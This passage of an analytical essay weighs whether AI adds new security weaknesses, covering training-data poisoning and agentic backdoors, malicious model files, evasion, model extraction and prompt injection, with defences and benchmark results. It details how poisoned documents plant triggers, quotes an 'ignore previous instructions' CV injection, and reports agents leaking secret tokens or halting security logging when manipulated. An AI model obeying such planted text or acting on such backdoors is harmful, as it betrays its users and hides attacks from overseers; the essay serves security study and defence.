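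The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the results. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

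Gibberish output is more of a nuisance than a break-in, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. The number also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that follows the main one. In that test, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, but it is less clear how an outsider would get access to fine-tuning data.

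By October 2026, researchers had tested a backdoor that would be more useful to a criminal. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), all Anthropic staff or fellows, built agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The agents learned from poisoned training data to download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, a single memorised command is enough for attacks devised after the model was trained.

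They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned, then gave each model three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent. One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not need to place the trigger there.

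After the clean training, the largest model produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts with the path trigger and on 10.5% with the rare string. This scoring favors the attacker because a prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the command. A chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests of ability.

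The most effective poisoned documents, which were also the least conspicuous, stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair. They produced the 92.7% success rate. Documents that imitated a conversation, with the trigger in the question and the command in the answer, reached only 3.2% with the path trigger on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that this may be because clean training overwrites an imitated response more easily than false knowledge.

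Their results also suggest that some backdoors need more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% of their training set was about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, still ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts, and this was a single run. Neither study poisoned a model as large as those the leading companies sell. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with model size and expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small models.

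### Poisoning as a supply-chain attack

The usual reply is that poisoning is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the victim gets from somebody else. Such attacks have affected conventional software for years. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes one against users of PyTorch, a popular library for building AI. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to the public index of Python packages. Test versions of PyTorch depended on a package of the same name from a different index, but the installation tool installed the public one instead. The false package sent usernames, network addresses and files to the attackers.

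The reply is right that the route is the same. One can test whether the weakness is also the same by asking what the victim would find if they inspected the parts, and what would happen if they rebuilt the product.

An analyst can find the instructions in torchtriton that read the files and send them away, but a poisoned document does no harm when opened. It may look like a damaged web page or a dull technical note, and it becomes harmful only through its effect on the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues report that filters for training data work best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it, so these filters are poorly suited to finding a few hundred poisoned documents among billions. The researchers also report a theoretical result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data unless the defender makes some assumption about the attack.

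Retraining a poisoned model on the same documents doesn't help much either, because it will probably produce the same backdoor. A victim of torchtriton, by contrast, can remove the attackers' code by deleting the package and installing the real one. Dataset publishers can provide cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a page changes. These catch an attacker who takes over a website after the publisher has recorded its contents, but not one who poisoned the page earlier, because the hash will match the poisoned version.

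Recompiling malicious source code doesn't remove the malice either, but a programmer who finds the bad lines can delete them and compile the program again at little cost. Repairing a model may require retraining it, which can be very expensive and can make it worse at its normal work, and sometimes no repair is feasible. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, list these differences among those between AI vulnerabilities and the vulnerabilities of traditional software. The list came out of a workshop whose organisers included Dempsey and Jonathan Spring. Spring, with Lai, also called AI a type of software system, so one can evidently believe both that AI is software and that its flaws are harder to fix.

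A developer who learns what the backdoor does has a better chance of finding the poisoned data. The poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments all contain the attacker's web address, so a search of the training text would find them. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", a method for tracing a bad output back to the training examples that caused it. Both methods help only after somebody has noticed the attack.

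Whether training data counts as an additional entry point depends on whose system it is. A hotel that rents the model behind its booking assistant has no training pipeline of its own. The term "supply-chain attack" describes its position well, because its supplier may deliver something faulty.

For the developer, the web crawler that gathers training text is an entry point, because it takes in data from strangers. Crawlers are older than language models, and people have long planted text on web pages to mislead search engines. But a planted page stops affecting search results once the search company removes it from its index, while a trained model still reflects a document after the developer deletes it. Millions of pages that nobody at the company chose or read can therefore change how the finished program behaves. This is the strongest argument that AI adds entry points, and it applies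 much more to the few companies that train models on web text than to the many that use them.

### Model files

Companies that don't train a model often download one, and the file can be dangerous in two quite different ways.

Many model files use Pickle, Python's own format for saving data. A Pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can therefore add an instruction that starts a program as soon as somebody loads the file. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* reports that people found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and were still finding models that exploited the same weakness a year later, although preventive measures existed by then.

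The survey describes a similar problem in Keras, another AI library, which lets developers store small custom functions inside a model. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode that guards against malicious functions. But to remain compatible, they still load files from older versions unsafely, so an attacker can use an old file to bypass the protection.

This is a conventional weakness, since programs without AI also load data files that can contain instructions. Developers can remove the danger by using a format that holds only numbers.

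A backdoor in the weights survives that remedy. Suppose a toy spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero. If somebody edits the file to give the word "zephyr" a weight of −50, any message that contains the word will get through. The file still holds only numbers, and the program that loads it works as its developers intended. A reviewer would probably notice the −50 in a filter this simple, but a language model has billions of weights, and its developers can't tell by looking at one of them what it contributes to an answer.

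| | Code hidden in the file | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker adds | Instructions for the computer | Changed numbers |
| When it takes effect | When somebody loads the file | When the trigger reaches the model |
| What it can do | Anything the loading program's privilege allows | Change the model's output, and so whatever the system does with that output |
| How a defender finds it | Scan for instructions that a model doesn't need | Test for a trigger that the defender doesn't know |
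| How a defender removes it | Load only the numbers | Alter, retrain or replace the model |

Backdoors existed before AI. A dishonest programmer can write a login page that accepts a secret password for every account, and this backdoor also does nothing until somebody enters that password. But an auditor with the source code can find the line that checks for the password, and even without the source code, a specialist can work out what each instruction in the program does. Vassilev and colleagues say organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights the way they can often audit open-source software.

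Some methods for detecting backdoors try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that reliably changes the model's answers. Another method trains a second model to tell backdoored models from clean ones, which can require thousands of example models. Most of this work concerns image classifiers with triggers that always look the same, and triggers that vary with the input would probably defeat many of the methods. Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical work on undetectable backdoors, though it is not yet known whether attackers could build them in practice.

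A buyer who tests a model only before quantising it can miss an attack. Quantising means rounding a model's weights to fewer digits, which companies often do to run a large model on a cheaper machine. Researchers have produced language models that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful when quantised with widely used methods. This is possible because different weights can round to the same number, as 0.6 and 1.4 both round to 1. An attacker therefore has some freedom to make the original model behave well without changing the rounded one.

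Conventional precautions still have some value. A digital signature shows that the model file comes from the named developer and that nobody has altered it on the way, which stops an attacker from swapping in a backdoored copy. It doesn't help if the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text, because the developer will sign the poisoned model.

The hidden code and the backdoor both arrive through an ordinary download, so neither creates a new kind of entry point into the company. Model files are therefore better evidence that AI adds a new weakness behind an old entry point than that it adds entry points.

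### Evasion

An attacker who can't touch the training data or the model file may still be able to send the model inputs. In evasion, the purpose is to get a wrong answer. The standard definition takes a model f and an input x, such as a photograph expressed as a list of pixel values. The attacker looks for a small change d such that

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

where ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the largest change allowed. The limit matters because the right answer is supposed to stay the same. If the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, a different answer would be no mistake. Researchers measure the size in several ways, for instance by the largest change to any one pixel or by the number of pixels changed.

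A change too small for a person to notice can alter a classifier's answer because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is above zero, and a certain photograph scores 1.5. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative weight, each by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer answers "cat".

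In a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient to find which direction to change each pixel. Attackers who can't see inside the model can estimate these directions from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to do this. Attackers can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the resulting input on the real model, since an input that works on one model often works on others.

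In documented cases, people have mostly used cruder means. ID.me, which verifies identity by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get forged driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A wig exploits the same gap between what the model measures and what its owner wants to know, although it isn't a small change in the sense of the definition.

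This problem is not new. Musser and colleagues point out that people have been trying to evade spam filters for decades. But many of those filters used machine learning, so the example doesn't show that attacks on AI are conventional, only that they are old. A better parallel is antivirus software that recognises a malicious program by an exact fingerprint. Changing one byte of the program alters the fingerprint and gets the program through. The definition above fits this case too, even though it involves no learning.

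The camera or upload form is also an ordinary entry point. Evasion of a learned model is different because developers don't know how to close the gap, whereas a maker of antivirus software can add the new fingerprint to the list. The best-supported defence is to generate deceptive inputs during training and teach the model the right answers, but this makes training more expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. It also isn't always clear what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make it harder for a face recognition system to identify them, which most people would consider reasonable.

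### Copying a model through its answers

Queries can also reveal the model itself. The simplest case takes only school mathematics. Suppose a lender sells a service that takes two facts about a customer, x₁ and x₂, and returns a probability p that the customer will miss a payment. Behind the service is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, which calculates

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

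The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are the lender's secret. A customer sends the input (0, 0) and receives a probability of 0.27. Putting that probability into the left side gives about −1, so b is −1. The input (1, 0) returns 0.73, which gives 1, so w₁ is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.38, which gives −0.5, so w₂ is 0.5. The customer has recovered the entire model, apart from rounding, with three valid queries. If the model used a hundred facts per customer, this would take 101 queries.

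Vassilev and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with the first such attacks on commercial machine-learning services, which targeted logistic regression and some other model types. Large neural networks are much harder to copy this way. In general, nobody can recover their exact weights, and even finding different weights that compute the same function is computationally intractable in the worst case.

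Parts of a large model can still leak. According to the taxonomy, Carlini and colleagues recovered the width and final layer of commercial language models in 2024. The attack relies on the model's last step, which multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed table W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Every set of 50,000 scores is then a mixture of the same 2,000 columns of W, whatever the prompt was. An attacker who collects the scores for 3,000 prompts will find that only 2,000 sets are independent and the rest are combinations of those, which reveals that the model's width is 2,000.

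The attacker can also use the same data to recover W, the final layer, up to a change of coordinates. If g is the internal list and A is any invertible table of the right size, then Wg = (WA)(A⁻¹g), so the attacker can't tell W from WA using the scores. The attacker learns nothing about the many layers before it. The attack also needs detailed scores, which is why Vassilev and colleagues suggest that providers limit how much detail their answers contain.

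An attacker who wants a cheap imitation of a model can train their own model on its answers, without recovering any weights. The imitation will have different weights and probably different weaknesses, but it may be good enough to sell. Hiding the scores does little to prevent this, because the attacker needs only the answers that customers pay for.

Queries can also leak training data and hidden instructions. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, and researchers have extracted email addresses from certain models at rates above 8%. Other researchers obtained operators' hidden instructions with a small set of fixed requests, such as asking a chatbot to repeat everything in the conversation so far. For some combinations of model and dataset, this worked for more than 60% of the instructions.

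### Permitted questions that give away a secret

However, an API is an ordinary entry point, and a company that already had a public API gains no new one under NIST's definition by putting a model behind it. The usual API defences are designed to catch callers without permission or malformed requests, but the lender's customer had permission and sent three well-formed requests. It is harder to say whether conventional software can also reveal a secret through queries it was right to answer.

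Copying a model by collecting its answers is similar to scraping a website. A shop's website will show anyone the price of any product, and a competitor can write a program that requests all of them. Each request is legitimate, and the harm comes from the number of requests. The defences are similar too, such as limits on how much one account may ask. But the competitor gets only a list of prices that the shop had already published, while someone who trains a model on another model's answers can get useful replies to questions they never asked the original.

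Statistical databases are a closer match. Suppose a company with 50 employees lets managers look up the average pay of any group of at least ten people. The average for everyone is $60,000, and the average for everyone except the director is $58,000. The totals are therefore $3,000,000 and $2,842,000, so a manager can work out that the director earns $158,000, even though both queries are allowed and neither answer alone reveals an individual's pay.

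This problem does not depend on AI. Vassilev and colleagues trace modern research on it to Dinur and Nissim, who showed that someone who asks for enough statistics can reconstruct the individual records behind them. The US Census Bureau studied the danger to its own data and, as a result, used differential privacy for the 2020 census, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. The noise also makes the figures less accurate.

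Secrets therefore leaked through permitted queries before anyone queried a language model. This is evidence against the claims that model queries are a new kind of entry point and that the weakness behind them is new. Leaks of training data are similar enough to the earlier leaks that the same defence works. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a single record, whether from a model trained on it or from a table of census figures.

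It doesn't protect the model, because it hides individual records and the model is a general rule. The lender's customer obtained everything the lender wanted to keep secret without learning anything about any borrower. Adding noise to the answers would slow the customer down, but it would also give honest customers worse predictions. Conventional systems can be copied in a similar way, since a patient competitor can work out an insurer's price formula by requesting many quotes, even if the formula was written by hand. But a large model is a far more valuable secret than most price formulas, and every useful answer reveals a little of it. The provider can require a login, limit queries and look for suspicious patterns, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined and well-funded attackers can get round such measures.

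## The view that old entry points now hide a new weakness

People who take an intermediate position in the dispute think that AI mostly adds new weaknesses at existing entry points. A backdoored model file, for example, reaches a company through an ordinary download, but the company can't find the backdoor by looking for malicious code. Emails, web pages and form fields were always entry points, but a language model now reads them, and text that did nothing to conventional software can make the model act for an attacker. The expected-loss sum therefore has the same number of terms, but the chance of a successful attack goes up.

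The clearest statement of this view is David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. David C, a technical director at the centre, had noticed that many security professionals thought prompt injection was similar to SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases. He considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection can be fully fixed, while prompt injection may never be.

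### Hidden text in a CV

His example is a system for recruiters. The developer writes an instruction for a language model to score CVs against the requirements, and the software adds each candidate's CV to that instruction. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter who opens the file sees nothing odd, but the model also reads the hidden sentence and may follow it.

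Security people call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chatbot. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, was an example of indirect prompt injection.

Recruiters accepted CVs from strangers long before they had language models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists other places where such instructions can arrive, including web pages, emails, log entries and database records, and none of these is new either. A candidate could already cheat a keyword filter by adding the right keywords in white text, but the worst result was a wrong score because the filter could only count words. If the model can also send emails or open other candidates' files, the candidate can use the hidden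 sentence to request those actions too.

### The same attempt on a database

SQL is the language in which many programs give commands to a database. Suppose the recruiters' website has a form on which candidates can correct their address. When candidate 412 enters "Leeds", a carelessly written program pastes the word into a command and sends it to the database:

`UPDATE candidates SET city = 'Leeds' WHERE id = 412`

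The quotation marks show the database where the name of the city begins and ends. A dishonest candidate can supply some extra ones by entering `Leeds', status = 'approved` as the city. The program pastes that in as well, and the database receives

`UPDATE candidates SET city = 'Leeds', status = 'approved' WHERE id = 412`

This is a valid command, so the database changes the city and approves the application.

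The remedy is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with gaps in it:

`UPDATE candidates SET city = ? WHERE id = ?`

The database determines from this that it must change one column in one row. The program supplies the values separately. The database stores whatever the candidate typed, including quotation marks, as the name of a city, and the candidate is still waiting for a decision. No wording gets around this, because the database never treats the value as part of a command.

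A language model has no gaps of this kind. The software turns the instruction and the CV into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers around the CV and tell the model that everything between them is data. This helps, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned to pay attention to them only from examples.

The text between the markers also has to affect the answer, since a model that ignored the CV couldn't score it. A database can store a city's name without interpreting it, but recruiters use a model so that the CV's content will decide the score. "I led a team of 40" should change the score and "approve this CV" shouldn't, and the model can distinguish them only by what the words mean.

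### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than as code injection. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in that directory.

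The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name wouldn't have solved the problem, because SYSX contained other sensitive files. He recommends capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no such capability to pass, so the compiler would never have to check whether a request is proper.

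Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes the same remedy for AI agents and predicts that many of them will become confused deputies. Capabilities would help with an agent that takes a file name from a stranger. But Hardy's compiler only lacked a way to say on whose behalf it was writing, and it never mistook the user's file name for an order from Tymshare. A mail assistant needs the user's permission to read and send messages. Even if it has a proper capability for each, a sentence in one message may still lead it to send another.

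For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but he argues that they can only make a model's confusion rarer or less harmful. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, he writes. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privilege than that person. Hardy wanted something similar for the compiler when it wrote to the user's file.

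### The objection that the fault is old

Mixing up instructions and data is one of the most familiar faults in computing, as David C himself points out. It also causes cross-site scripting, in which text that an attacker gets onto a web page runs as code in other people's browsers, and buffer overflows, in which overlong input spills into memory the program uses for something else. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Gilles Walbrou, chief technology officer of the security firm DataDome, says that prompt injection isn't really new, citing SQL injection, but adds that an agent is a less static target.

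This describes the fault fairly, but the older versions of it have remedies. Databases have parameterised queries, and some ARM processors tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tag. Both remedies work because the machine already handled instructions and data differently, and the bug was that one could be treated as the other. A language model has no such difference for a remedy to enforce.

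According to David C, attacks using the older fault, SQL injection, peaked around 2010, when SQL was a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. He fears the same will happen now that developers are building language models into most applications.

### The objection that it resembles deceiving an employee

Companies have long faced swindlers who talk an accounts clerk into making a payment without exploiting any software flaw. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security firm Ox Security describes attacks on AI agents in much the same way in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026). He says the agent already has the permissions, and attackers "just have to convince it to use them".

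Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 and flagged some as suspicious. Of the flagged MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents), 22% contained prompt injection or malicious tool descriptions, and 16% contained code that ran on installation or import. For the flagged agent skills (packaged instructions for agents), the figures were 26% and 0%. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't measure how common the problem is, but they suggest that some attackers now use text to manipulate agents where they would once have needed code.

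An experiment by AE Studio also supports the comparison. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that testers gave coding agents a bug to fix and a secret token they were told never to share. In return for help, 24 other AI agents on a help forum demanded the token and asked the coding agent to run an installation script. Across 181 trials, the coding agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. If nobody on the ordinary forum asked for the token, much of that gap may come from the request rather than from group pressure. Most of the leaked secrets came from two families of models, DeepSeek and GLM, so the agents, like people, differed in how easily they were fooled.

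Copies of the same model differ far less than people do. An attacker can test attacks on the model that the victim uses, discard those that fail and send one that worked. The same attack can also work on different models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which attack strategies worked across 21 of 41 test scenarios and on several model families.

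Attackers can now also use persuasion where there was never an employee to persuade. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point told Clubic about a company that used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Attackers wrote an instruction in a web request header that accepts free text, telling the agent to stop logging traffic from a certain address for the next ten minutes. The agent complied, and the attackers' traffic went unrecorded until a final hidden message told the agent to return to normal. Conventional logging software would have stored the instruction as text and kept logging.

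The comparison with an employee is still useful for choosing defences. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI compares an agent to a support worker who can issue refunds only up to a limit that ordinary software enforces. A company sets such a limit because it expects someone to fool the worker eventually. The comparison therefore supports David C's claim that some risk will remain, even though it makes the weakness look less strange.

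### Defences that work on the text

Whether prompt injection can be fixed depends partly on where the defence is applied. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the defences into three families. Filters screen what the agent reads and discard anything that looks like an injection. Prompt-level defences keep the data but help the model recognise it as data, for instance by marking it, repeating the user's request after it, or training the model to give some messages priority over others. System-level defences restrict what the agent can do. Filters and prompt-level defences make it harder for an injection to pass as a legitimate instruction, but they don't change what counts as "instruction-like text".

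The simplest filter looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against it because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A filter that uses a trained model catches more, but it can discard data the agent needs along with the attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested one such filter, PromptGuard, which removes any email or document it flags. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own defence, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

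Retraining a model on known attacks can also leave it vulnerable. The same researchers ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They then trained one copy of the model on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. At worst, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The rates are high by design, because the researchers picked tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist the wording but remained open to different attacks.

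Their own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. This gap is typical of the field. *CARI* (2026) reviews such defences and notes that methods that look effective against a fixed set of attacks may still be bypassed, as shown by tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence.

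### Design patterns that limit what the text can do

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that some injections will succeed against the model, and they try to make the system around it safe. They point out that researchers haven't solved the related problem of evasion in computer vision after more than ten years. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to build agents on this principle.

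- In the action-selector pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot might fetch a link to the last order or point to the password settings. Text in the data can't influence the model, but the developer has to foresee every useful request.
- In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. An injection can't add a call, though it can still alter what goes into one.
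- In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only something harmless, such as yes or no. If the agent is looking for invoices to send to the accounts department, the worst a malicious file can do is pass itself off as an invoice.
- In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model puts its answer in a variable, which the privileged model can pass on without seeing what is inside.
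- In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task in advance, and the program calls the tools and the quarantined models.
- In the context-minimisation pattern, the system deletes the user's message once it has turned the message into, say, a database query. A car buyer who slips in a demand for a huge discount finds that the demand is gone by the time the model writes the quote.

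An injection can sometimes do a lot of harm without breaking the assistant's plan. Suppose an assistant has committed to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. A malicious file could still make it find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. The assistant could ask the user to confirm each step, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect tired or overloaded users to approve unsafe actions.

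### How CaMeL works and what it costs

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, puts the code-then-execute pattern into practice. As *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, CaMeL takes the control flow and the data flow from a trusted request. The control flow is the order of the steps, and the data flow is which result goes into which later step. Take a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe:

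1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has the entries formatted and emails the result to John Doe.
2. Conventional software runs the program and fetches the calendar entries, some of which may come from strangers.
3. A quarantined model without tools formats the entries.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the email, it checks whether a policy allows data from that source to go to that recipient.

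If a stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the schedule to another address, the instruction can't change the program, which was written before the invitation was read. A parameterised query protects a database in much the same way, by fixing the structure of the command before the untrusted text arrives. The invitation can still corrupt the text of the email to John Doe, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the pattern can't prevent this.

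*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested how much each part of CaMeL contributes. The attacks tried to make an agent take a wrong value from its data, for example by imitating the characters that separate fields. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without the defence. Separating the two models reduced this to 25.0%, and tracking the data under explicit policies reduced it only to 23.1%. The strictest version, which also tracks indirect influence, reduced it to zero. Influence is indirect when, for example, a stranger's message never appears in an email but determines whether the program sends it.

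That result counts against the claim that nobody can build a system that withstands injection. But it depends on having the right policies, and the paper adds that complete policies are much harder to define outside a test. An office assistant would need a rule for every legitimate way a document may influence an email, and a missing rule either lets an attack through or blocks somebody's work.

The larger drawback is that the agent can no longer complete some tasks, because it has to decide on its steps before it has seen the data. An agent that answers questions from a database cannot look at the results, notice that they are insufficient and try another query. A file assistant has trouble whenever the next command depends on the outcome of the last one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little in most uses, since a stranger's message should rarely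 determine which actions it takes. But one of their examples is a request to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The program can pass the sender's question to a search, and a malicious sender can then ask for something confidential.

These designs remove some of the flexibility people buy agents for, whereas a parameterised query removes nothing a web developer wanted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think fully general agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. The claim that prompt injection can't be fully fixed is therefore strongest for agents expected to do anything, and fairly weak for assistants with only a few tasks.

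### Success rates in recent tests

Most companies use general agents without such guarantees, so it matters how often injections work on these agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models as the models called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Some succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

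Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI security. A single strong attack got past the safeguards of Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, while attackers succeeded in 33.6% of cases with 10 attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Some of the test cases must therefore be much harder to break than others, so the average success rate is a poor guide to how easily the weakest can be broken.

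How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The later Opus 4.8 was tested at coding with a tool that adapts its attacks, and single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The difference between the two coding results may therefore be due more to the attackers than to the models.

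In July 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of several models on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the comparison, a table of how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
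| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% on a single attempt. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although the benchmark is Gray Swan's. Gray Swan also runs recurring public contests with the UK AI Security Institute and major developers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the contest scenarios include leaking private data, destroying data and making unintended payments.

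The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result, with no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The title may be too hopeful, because if 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain none of them about 7% of the time. The security vendor PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks work on leading models from every provider when the models work as agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

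OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, but it has since called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave another model, GPT-6 Sol, a score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The lower score is for attacks that arrive in other people's documents, and an agent's user can do least about those.

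The newer figures show that developers can make successful injection much rarer, which David C never denied, but a low rate does not fix the weakness. If an attacker sent one malicious email to 100,000 assistants and 0.2% of them complied, as in the test of Opus 5, the attacker would have about 200 victims. A parameterised query would leave no victims, however the attacker worded the input, and the developer knows this from how the query works, without testing it.

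### Attacks that use both kinds of weakness

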